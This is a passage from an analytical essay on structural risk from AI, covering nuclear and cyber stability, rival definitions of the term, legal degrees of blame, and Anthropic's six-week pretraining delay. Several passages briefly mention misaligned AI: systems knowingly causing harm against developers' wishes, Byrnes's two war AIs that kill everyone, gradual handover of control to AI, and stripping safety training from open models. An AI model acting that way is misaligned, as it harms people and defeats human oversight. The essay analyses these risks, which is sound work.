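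The political scientist James Fearon makes a more general argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays about AI that can match people at most kinds of work. A disarming strike involves thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target, so an AI system may be unable to estimate the chance of success reliably, however clever it is. A country that fears such a strike could also add to its present forces by, for example, putting missile submarines in a large inland lake or hiding nuclear weapons inside the enemy's territory in advance. Fearon mentions these as possibilities, and some would be very dangerous in themselves.

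Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that AI will soon let one great power disarm another. It is weaker against Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern, which was the fear of such a strike. Fearon accepts that frightened states may respond with costly and risky measures, and thinks war is more likely to start from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, writes that what leaders believe about a rival's AI matters more for stability than what that AI can do.

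Both sides also make assumptions about speed. Lalwani said that a very sudden advance in AI could change the answer, because countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. Small arsenals are another weak point. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) notes that Britain and France have never tried to match Russia's arsenal because they were confident that enough of their own weapons would survive. If sensors made that doubtful, the two countries would have a reason to build more.

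### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close their rivals are. Governments then assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962. If progress were quick and visible, she thinks, governments could form similar expectations and make fewer mistakes. This is nearly the opposite of the view held by those who want to slow AI down. Advanced AI might then help prevent crises, for example by simulating how an adversary would interpret a blockade.

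Like Geist and Lohn, Kreps thinks uncertainty is dangerous. But her remedy depends more on visibility than on speed. She assumes that governments can see some indicators of their rivals' progress, such as test results and how much computing power they use. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its capabilities while others reveal theirs. A fast, secret race would give governments just as little information and less time to respond.

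Speed also leaves less time to protect submarines or repair software. Miles Brundage, who wrote the next essay in the collection, argues that the pace is destabilising because companies and governments will neglect safety to keep up. He expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps thought full general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. Her proposal seems most useful if governments take the part about openness seriously and treat the part about acceleration with caution.

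### Cyber conflict

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other military example was cyber conflict. Governments break into foreign computer networks partly for defence, to learn what a rival's hackers are planning. But an attacker also needs access to a network in advance, so a government that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell spying from the first stage of an attack, and in a crisis it may assume the worst. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI would worsen this problem, known as the cybersecurity dilemma, by helping attackers more than defenders.

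Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe examined this assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which asks what happens when both sides invest more, as they might if AI made hacking and defending cheaper. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, extra investment helped the attacker at first, then the defender once investment was high enough.

Suppose a piece of software has 20 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently and equally well, and defenders repair every flaw they find. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that attackers find at least one that defenders miss is about 18 per cent. If each side finds a flaw half the time, the attackers' chance of finding one that defenders miss rises to 99.7 per cent. If each side finds a flaw 99 per cent of the time, that chance falls back to about 18 per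 cent, because defenders have repaired nearly everything attackers could find.

By this reasoning, better AI could make networks much less safe for some years and then safer than before. But defenders often repair flaws late, or can't repair old equipment at all. The result also depends on both sides having similar tools.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploiting flaws helps attackers more directly than defenders, who mainly need to find and fix them. But Anthropic's decision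 gave some defenders a head start. Winter-Levy calls the balance an open question, which still seems right.

The worst case would be an attack on the networks that carry nuclear orders. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a country's early-warning systems but might confuse them, delay them or make officials trust them less. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, but notes that the attackers would need lasting access, which the other side might discover. The discovery could itself start an escalation. Fearon suggests that the threat of tampering may also strengthen deterrence. If both sides suspect that intruders have tampered with their systems, neither can be sure a complicated attack would work, so both may be a little more careful about starting one.

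### Weapons at machine speed

According to Bob Work, the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only in response to an adversary's. If every government followed this rule and could see what the others had, none would be the first to adopt autonomous weapons.

A drone that waits for a human operator's approval may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update might turn one into the other. A government that only suspects its rival of making this change could decide that Work's condition has been met. This is a harder form of Jervis's problem of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones, because the important difference may not be visible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, therefore propose that leading countries and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI easier to recognise.

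Some strategists have applied Work's reasoning to nuclear weapons. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated retaliation system based on AI. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use, and describes the opposing view that it would be highly dangerous.

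Governments have moved away from full automation in their public commitments. Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices in 2022, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden stressed that humans should control nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues warn that governments mean different things by human control and may change their minds if they see an advantage in speed. An officer with a minute to decide may also approve whatever the computer recommends.

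### What nuclear states have done

There is good evidence that a country can change its behaviour when it fears that its hidden weapons could be found. Geist and Lohn report that Russia once planned to rely on missile trucks and scrap its large silo-based missiles. It then became worried about American threats to the trucks and invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which it would probably have to launch during an attack. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could cross an ocean and avoid missile defences. Russia did all this even though AI had not made the trucks easy to find.

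It is much harder to show that AI has had such effects. Su and colleagues write that almost all nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, in large part because of emerging technologies such as AI. They cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that the United States should build missile trucks in case AI and better sensors expose its submarines. But this was only a recommendation. American officials believe China may be preparing to launch on warning, but Su and colleagues say no one has yet directly linked AI to such efforts. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect China's arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A country might do this because it feared its weapons were vulnerable or because it wanted more influence.

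The closest thing to a test came in May 2025, when India fired supersonic BrahMos missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the government had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead. That is the kind of pressure Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, but it came mainly from the missile's speed and the short distance between the two countries, and it would have been about the same without AI.

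The 2019 argument is convincing about how fear could lead a defensive state to take dangerous risks, but only moderately convincing about AI as the source of that fear. The United States, Russia and probably China have enough weapons, and enough ways to hide them, that a successful disarming strike looks unlikely in the near future. The argument is stronger for countries with small arsenals or nearby enemies, and for cyber intrusions, where the pressure to take such risks already exists and AI is improving quickly.

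The nuclear case also fits the single-actor test less well than the avalanche comparison suggests. Much of what China and Russia fear is American technology, so the United States could reduce the danger considerably on its own, for example by keeping the weapons that threaten missile trucks out of range. It would be more likely to do so if its rivals accepted similar limits.

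## Is structural risk a distinct kind of risk, or is the term too vague?

Most writers on structural risk would count both the Uber crash and a nuclear crisis caused by better sensors as examples, though the two have little in common. In the crash, commercial pressure may have affected what engineers did with AI, while in the crisis AI would affect the pressure on governments. The term may describe something they share, or it may be so broad that it covers everything.

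Writers have defined structural risk in at least four ways. The differences matter a lot for claims that structural risk is large, neglected or worth funding, but very little for the point that AI can cause harm without a malfunction or a malicious user.

### Four definitions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a perspective but gave no rule for deciding whether a particular risk is structural, only a list of questions and the assumption behind the single-actor test. They thought analysts could also use the perspective to look for benefits, such as AI that improves governments' incentives by making a treaty easier to verify. Looking for benefits would make little sense if "structural" named a group of dangers.

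In 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, because they had noticed people using the term for different ideas. They called structural risk "first and foremost" a perspective. Someone who takes it examines how incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. Clarke and Whittlestone then used the perspective to pick out two groups of risks:

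- **AI risks with structural causes.** Incentives lead people to build, release or use AI dangerously. For example, researchers may gain prestige by publishing a language model that other people then use to spread misinformation.
- **"Non-AI" risks with AI among their causes.** AI changes people's incentives, and the harm that follows need not involve AI. A nuclear war that starts because AI exposed one side's missiles belongs here.

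These groups correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions, how structure affects AI and how AI affects structure. Both overlap with accidents and misuse, as Clarke and Whittlestone intended.

The most precise definition comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work. Dafoe, who had joined the company by then, was a co-author. The paper divides the dangers into four areas according to the kind of remedy each needs. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against those wishes. Mistakes are harms that the system didn't know it would cause. Structural risks are harms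 that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented just by "changing one person's behaviour", aligning a single system better with its developer's intentions or improving its safeguards.

This turns the single-actor test into a definition but changes it slightly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether the level of risk would fall, while Shah and colleagues asked whether a harm would have been prevented. Keeping one skier off a slope that is about to give way may prevent an avalanche at ten in the morning without much changing the chance of one that day. So the answer under DeepMind's definition depends on how precisely one describes the harm.

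The broadest definition comes from Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defined structural risks as the "dynamics" that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider society, including chains of events, incentives and inequalities of power. Kilian's revised version of May 2025 has three classes:

- **Prior structural causes.** Existing pressures or customs make AI more dangerous, as when a company releases a model before testing it properly because a competitor is close behind.
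- **Prior AI causes.** AI changes society, as when recommendation software gradually steers people towards more extreme material.
- **Harmful feedback loops.** Each side's response gives the other a reason to go further. In Kilian's example, China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted sales of advanced chips, which created a black market and sped up China's own chip-making.

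Kilian admits that this classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because every cause in a loop is also an effect. Kilian introduces structural risks as a distinct category but later writes that they are clearer as a perspective.

### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four cases. The verdicts for DeepMind's definition are the least certain, because Shah and colleagues did not discuss these cases as structural risks.

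| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Clarke and Whittlestone | Shah and colleagues | Kilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm disables a safety feature under market pressure, and someone dies | Structure affects AI; also an accident | AI risk with structural causes; also partly an accident | Not structural, if one manager could have kept the feature on | Prior structural cause |
| Better sensors make a government fear for its nuclear weapons, and a crisis escalates | AI affects structure | Non-AI risk with AI among its causes | Structural, unless one leader's restraint would have ended the crisis | Prior AI cause; a feedback loop if both sides keep reacting |
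| AI favours large firms until one of them dominates a market | AI affects structure | Non-AI risk with AI among its causes | Structural, if another firm would otherwise have become dominant | Prior AI cause or feedback loop |
| A terrorist makes a pathogen with an openly released model | Misuse, perhaps with structural causes | Either group, or both | Misuse, not structural | Prior structural cause and prior AI cause |

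Of the four definitions, only DeepMind's can exclude a case. Under the other three, the analyst always finds something structural and then decides what to call it. This is expected if structural risk is a perspective, since a perspective can be applied to any case. It is more of a problem for Kilian, whose three classes are supposed to sort risks.

The pathogen example shows the difference most clearly. For Shah and colleagues, the terrorist is a user who intends harm against the developer's wishes, and the attack would not have happened if that person had behaved differently. Kilian lists the custom of sharing models openly among the prior structural causes, and the use of an AI system to design a biological weapon among the prior AI causes. The same sequence of events therefore belongs to two classes. Clarke and Whittlestone's scheme gives a similar result, because incentives to publish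 may explain why the model was available, and AI may also have sped up the biology that made the pathogen possible.

Even DeepMind's verdict changes if we ask about the risk of any such attack over the next ten years. Kilian notes that users can remove an open model's safety training with some basic further training, so the developer's precautions may not last. If several equally capable models are free to download, a company protects hardly anyone by keeping its own model private. The risk then looks structural, although each attack is still misuse.

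The phrase "one person's behaviour" causes difficulty in the case of the disabled safety feature. If a chief executive could have ordered the feature back on, the death is not structural. But if a committee of twelve had voted unanimously to disable it, no single member could have changed the result, so the death might count as structural even though one firm was entirely responsible. Shah and colleagues probably didn't intend this. Replacing "person" with "person or organisation" would fix the problem but would also exclude some cases that people usually call structural, such as a nuclear danger that one government could greatly reduce by itself.

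Whether the monopoly is a structural harm depends on why the firm became dominant. If AI gives every large firm an advantage over small ones, stopping the winner would only let the runner-up take its place. If the firm won by threatening its suppliers, a change in its own conduct might have prevented the monopoly. Nobody can tell the cause from the description alone, so economists would have to study the market.

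### What share of AI risk is structural?

The main objection to the term is that nearly every risk has structural causes, so the term seems to distinguish nothing. Measuring how much of a risk is structural is also difficult, because the shares assigned to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose a disaster happens if and only if developers are in a hurry and their system has a dangerous flaw. If the chance of hurry is 50 per cent and the chance of a flaw is 20 per cent, independently, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. Removing either the hurry or the flaw would prevent the disaster, so the risk seems both entirely structural and entirely technical, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

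Remedies are easier to compare. In this example, halving either the chance of hurry or the chance of a flaw reduces the risk of disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, so a funder can ask which would cost less. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly recommended asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk compared with other measures. They thought it made no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

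One could instead call a risk structural when incentives are its main cause. Clarke and Whittlestone allowed for this in a footnote but warned that the category's boundaries would be vague. In the example, neither hurry nor the flaw is the main cause. Clarke later became more doubtful about the whole scheme, writing in a comment under the post that it "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke thought the important point was that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could label each case by whichever was mostly to blame, but it was unclear what "mostly" meant.

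The label also doesn't indicate how likely or how bad a harm is. A nuclear war that starts because of better sensors would be catastrophic but is probably unlikely, while some loss of privacy is much more likely and much less severe. Both can be structural, so a ministry that set aside part of its AI budget for structural risk would still not know whether to spend it on arms control or data protection.

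Despite these problems, the AI researcher David Krueger made the kind of claim that Clarke and Whittlestone had advised against. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that "the large majority" of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, Krueger reasoned, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some extra danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore expected unregulated companies to deploy AI recklessly, as they would any technology that can seriously harm outsiders.

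Krueger recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, even though it says that such proportions make no sense. The two positions are compatible if Krueger meant that better incentives would prevent most of the AI catastrophes that might otherwise happen. That claim is meaningful and may be true, but Krueger gave no estimate to support it, and it doesn't follow that technical work matters less. In the example of the hurried developers, either better incentives or better engineering would prevent every disaster. Krueger also pointed out that a structural catastrophe can involve an out-of-control AI system.

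Kilian cites both Krueger and Clarke as researchers who think that most AI risks are inherently structural. This is roughly right for Krueger, but Clarke and Whittlestone wrote only that one can examine any risk from a structural perspective, which doesn't imply that most risks are inherently structural. The mistake is easy to make because "structural" refers both to a way of looking at risk and to a kind of risk.

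### Can researchers do without the term?

Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* suggests that structural risks can be classified without a category of their own, at least for some purposes. It lists value erosion under "AI-enabled dystopia", beside permanent dictatorship, and the weakening of nuclear deterrence under technologies that could cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Grouping dangers this way makes it easier to see how bad each outcome would be, but gives less guidance on what to do.

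One reader suggested replacing the heading "AI-enabled dystopia" with "Long-term AI misuse", and Clarke agreed with most of that reader's suggestions. The new heading would have made value erosion a kind of misuse. But a company that reads its customers' messages only to keep up with a rival need not intend any harm, and it does not choose the larger loss of privacy. This is only one comment on one post, but it shows how people may put competitive harms into the nearest familiar category when they have no separate place for them.

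*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), from the French Center for AI Safety, keeps the idea of structural risk but drops the term. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which include mass unemployment and concentrated power, and treats races between developers as an "amplifier" that makes all three worse. In effect, this separates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions. AI's effects on society become a category of risk, while the effects of competition on AI become something that can aggravate any category. This avoids the question of what share of AI risk consists of races.

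The drawback of Grey and Segerie's scheme is that competition can also cause systemic harm directly. Employers who replace their staff because rivals have done so face much the same pressure as a developer who skips a test to keep up, but the scheme puts the resulting unemployment in one place and the race in another. Grey and Segerie accepted that their categories overlap, and cited an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many did not fit any single category.

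### How precise does the term need to be?

The term "structural risk" doesn't need to be very precise for Clarke and Whittlestone's main use. A doctor who asks every patient about their work doesn't need a complete list of occupational diseases, and sometimes the job has nothing to do with the illness. Similarly, the structural perspective can help an investigator even though it applies to everything, provided that "incentives made little difference" remains a possible answer. In the Uber case, asking about rules led to firmer evidence than asking about rivals.

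This defence does not cover claims about the size or priority of structural risk. Anyone who says structural risk is neglected has to say which risks they mean.

The single-actor test can help if people apply it to one case at a time and treat the result as a matter of degree. The question is then how much of the harm any single participant could remove by behaving differently. The robot's designer could remove nearly all of the harm to the vase. Among the 600 commuters, one person who switched to the bus would reduce the total delay by about a third of one per cent. Even without an exact threshold, the traffic jam is clearly structural and the robot's damage clearly is not.

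Races among a few companies fall in between. In the earlier illustration with two labs, one lab can remove only an eighth of the risk if its rival's behaviour is fixed, but more than 60 per cent if the rival sees and believes the lab's commitment to complete safety. An analyst therefore has to specify how rivals would respond, which harm is at issue, and whether a government that sets the rules counts as a participant. Two analysts may disagree about whether a race is structural only because they make different assumptions about one of these points.

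Defenders of the term can also point out that the categories of accident and misuse are themselves blurry. Brundage and colleagues counted unintended algorithmic bias as misuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted it as an accident. Shah and colleagues add a third label by listing unfair loan decisions as an example of misalignment, because the cause lies within the system or its training. This classification depends on a very broad idea of what an AI system "knows", which they had to explain separately. By contrast, they call it a mistake if a system tells a joke about death to someone who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral.

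Some cases fit neither accident nor misuse. In the discussion under Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined two countries at war, each with an extremely capable AI system that its generals have told to win. Together, the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes considered this neither an accident, because each system did what its side wanted, nor misuse, because neither side had to be villainous. He thought such cases were unusual and that the distinction between intended and unintended behaviour was still fairly solid. Krueger thought the distinction was less solid, since it would be odd to say that the designers intended to kill everyone.

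People also disagree about how the terms assign blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, wrote in the same discussion that calling something an accident often sounds like blaming the manufacturer, while calling it structural sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought "accident" had the opposite effect. Even if the structural label lets people off too easily, it may still describe something real.

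Accidents and misuse also have blurred edges, but this only partly defends the term "structural risk", because they still have clear central cases, such as the broken vase for accidents and phishing for misuse. Structural risk has clear cases too, such as the traffic jam and the damage to the ozone layer. In both, the technology worked, nobody was trying to do harm, and no single participant could have solved the problem. Clarke and Whittlestone found similar cases among possible AI harms, including monopolies and scenarios in which companies and armies gradually hand control to AI systems because it is the only way to stay competitive.

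Harms like these are a distinct kind, and DeepMind's definition comes close to describing them. The Uber crash, the best-known example in the literature, was instead an accident, which pressure on the company may have made more likely. It would be clearer to write "structural causes" for cases like this and keep "structural risk" for harms that would remain even if every system worked and any one participant behaved better.

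### Can the idea make predictions that could fail?

To show that structural causes are important, someone has to predict what will happen when incentives change and then check. Better definitions would not be enough. Kilian proposed a way to study structural risk systematically, beginning with an index like those that investors use to judge a country's political stability. It would have four parts: how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have adopted it, whether AI policy is improving, and how much people and organisations depend on AI. Analysts would put each measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and combine them into a total.

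Researchers would then use the scores to set up an agent-based model, a simulation in which software agents representing companies, criminals or governments follow set rules and affect one another. They could run it hundreds or thousands of times with different rules, turn the results into scenarios, and test possible decisions in wargames. Kilian thought this could reveal unexpected effects.

The index has some practical problems. Kilian suggests using press reports to measure military adoption, but a rise in reports could mean that armies are using more AI or that journalists have become more interested in it. The total also depends on how much weight each part gets, which Kilian doesn't specify. If all parts count equally, a country that adopts AI quickly and governs it well could get the same score as one that adopts it slowly and governs it badly, though they may face different dangers.

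Kilian acknowledged that measuring structural risk seems "implausible or, at the very least, difficult and imprecise" and that the index would not measure any specific risk. The paper contains no scores, simulation results or forecasts, so none of its proposals has yet produced a testable prediction. Kilian might reply that prediction was never the purpose. The scenarios are meant to help officials prepare for surprises, and Kilian doubted that anyone could forecast unprecedented events from past data. Scenarios can be useful without predicting anything, but they don't show how likely the outcomes are. A claim that structural causes drive most AI risk needs that sort of evidence.

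Researchers could in principle test the index by publishing scores for 50 countries, predicting that serious AI incidents will be more common in those with high scores, and checking the results after three years. If incidents were no more common in those countries, that would count against either the index or the theory behind it.

Simulation has progressed since Kilian's paper, but mostly as a source of ideas. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still listed predictive simulations of networks of AI systems among the tools researchers might find useful to develop. By October 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* described a working model of the institutions that test and buy AI. The model has six AI providers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media organisation, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In one version, language models make the institutions' monthly decisions.

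The model's designers call it a "hypothesis generator" and do not claim that it proves any particular failure will happen. They also acknowledge some results, such as a gap between test scores and customer satisfaction, follow partly from how they built the model. If a model assumes that providers can raise their scores without improving their products, it is unsurprising that some simulated providers do so.

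Another problem with using language models to play companies is that a model may not understand the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the AI race game that people had played in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Before interpreting the choices, they checked whether the models could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs. Models could be good at recalling the rules and still poor at the other two tasks. Changing the required answer format, while keeping the rules the same, could also change how models played later in the game.

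Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often could respond very differently to a rival's last move, so a simulation might produce a believable overall result for the wrong reasons. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Unsafe behaviour did not rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the patterns varied between models. These results neither support nor refute the idea that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the models may not have been reasoning about competition.

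Experiments with people provide better tests. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier work and report that people often take more risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they have little chance of winning. One would expect this from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about winner-take-all competition. The size of the effect depends on the details of the contest, and most of these experiments did not involve a technology that becomes more dangerous as people rush it.

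Fernández Domingos and Han's game had that element. In one of their fuller statistical models, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round, though they found this pattern only after their planned tests had failed. To explain the results, they simulated players using four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. When more successful strategies spread quickly in the simulation, the copiers who start unsafe dominate at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and the copiers who start safe dominate at 90 per cent. The participants behaved almost identically at these two levels. The simulation matched their behaviour best when it included a lot of randomness, and Fernández Domingos and Han chose those settings after seeing the data.

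A direct test of whether competition makes developers less careful would keep the danger fixed and vary the number of rivals or the winner's share of the prize. If people took about the same risks in every group, that would be evidence against the claim that competition has this effect.

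## If incentives are to blame, what can one company do, and who is responsible?

Someone who hears that incentives caused a disaster may conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Herwig objected to the idea that Europe slid into war in 1914 partly for this reason. The same worry came up about AI in January 2023, in the discussion under Krueger's post on accidents and misuse.

Krueger disliked the words "accident" and "misuse" for what they imply about the people involved. Krueger wrote that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, although they "should have known better" and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests a supervillain who set out to destroy the world and succeeded.

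Shah thought that the word "structural" excused people from blame and that "accident" did not. Shah's example was the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. People call those crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", but thought that people who hear only about accidents will ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

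The Boeing case supports both points. The company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, which is a structural cause, but people at Boeing still made choices that others can reasonably condemn.

Other readers disagreed about what "accident" means. Olivier Coutu wrote that road-safety specialists were dropping the word because it suggests that no one is at fault. Byrnes answered that the US presidential commission on Three Mile Island had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Another reader proposed "recklessness" instead, but Rob Bensinger expected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about somebody else.

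A structural explanation leaves room for blame, because the single-actor test and responsibility concern different things. The test measures how much the risk would fall if one participant behaved differently, while responsibility depends on what that participant knew and could have done. Suppose ten factories dump waste into a river, and the waste from any three is enough to kill the fish. If one factory stops, the fish still die, but an owner who knows what the waste does has still helped to poison the river.

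### Degrees of blame

Krueger's post included a slide on how the law grades blame, with credit to Henry Ashton for the original. Suppose an AI company releases a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The company's share of the blame depends on its state of mind:

- **Intent.** The company wanted the hospital's computers to fail.
- **Oblique intent.** The company wanted something else, such as sales, but knew that the shutdown was virtually certain to follow.
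- **Recklessness.** The company knew there was a serious risk and took it without a good enough reason.
- **Negligence.** The company didn't notice the risk, but a reasonable developer would have.
- **Accident.** Even a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the shutdown or prevented it.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that the law often requires at least recklessness for a crime, while courts handle most negligence through civil claims. "Accident" and "misuse" describe the two ends of this scale of fault. Krueger told Byrnes that "A known side-effect is not an accident," and expected most of the danger to come from the middle of the scale.

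Pressure from a competitor does not by itself move anyone down the scale of culpability. A manager who knows that an untested system might kill people, and releases it because a rival launches next week, has consciously taken the risk. The rival's launch explains the decision and could affect whether the risk was reasonable, but beating a competitor by a week is a much weaker reason than getting a vaccine to people during an epidemic.

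Doing what everyone else does is not always a defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a gale, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Competition also gives companies a reason not to find out how dangerous their products are, since a bad test result might force a delay. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes the legal concept of "willful blindness", in which people avoid learning the truth because they expect that knowing it would get them into more trouble. The law punishes them more harshly than people who were ignorant for innocent reasons.

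Blame is less useful for judging risks that add up. Ashton warns that when an automated system repeats an action many times, a tiny chance of harm each time can become a high chance overall. Similarly, if five companies each accept an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent. A court that examined the companies separately would see only the 2 per cent. Courts also tend to look first at the person nearest the harm, as in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the car's operator and found no basis for charging Uber.

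### Six weeks at Anthropic

A company could accept all of this and still say that its restraint would change little because its rivals would carry on. We can check this claim against a case from 2026. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset.

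Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it gave up about half of that lead.

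The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

The estimate is so low largely because, in the model, Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods in December, so a training run started in January can be better than one started in November. Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low. On this estimate, the delay hurts Anthropic a lot but changes the world's timetable very little, as one would expect in a race that fails the single-actor test.

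But the model measures only time, so it leaves out any gains in security and alignment, which were the reasons for the delay. If six weeks of work prevented a theft of the weights, that would have done far more good than three extra days. It also leaves out the effect on other companies. Anthropic may have more influence when it asks a rival or a government to accept limits if it has already accepted some itself.

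Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how much the company gave up. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. This is plausible, but an outside inspection would be stronger evidence.

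### Will rivals follow?

Amodei has long argued that rivals copy good practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

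The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that hiring has this effect but doubts that Anthropic's approach is worthwhile overall. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers the "top" far too low. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

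If copying is too slow, a company could stop and try to persuade the others to stop too. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explained why Anthropic might not want to do this. If its leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well when they build advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when someone else does, they would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

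Whether one company should stop depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose a pause that everyone joined would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. Stopping would then be better if the company thought it had more than a 57 per cent chance of persuading the others to join. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is partly about how likely others are to follow.

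In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested a less risky way for a company to pause alone. The company stops training, moves its researchers to alignment and product work, and starts again if nobody joins it. If a failed attempt lost the company only a little of its lead, and the chance of a good outcome fell from 80 to 78 per cent, the pause would be worth trying with a 12 per cent chance of success. Irving added that a company can define a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It may be harder to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing.

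Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised campaigners for focusing on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took Irving's side but noted that Alexander still supported a global pause, so the practical differences were smaller than they looked.

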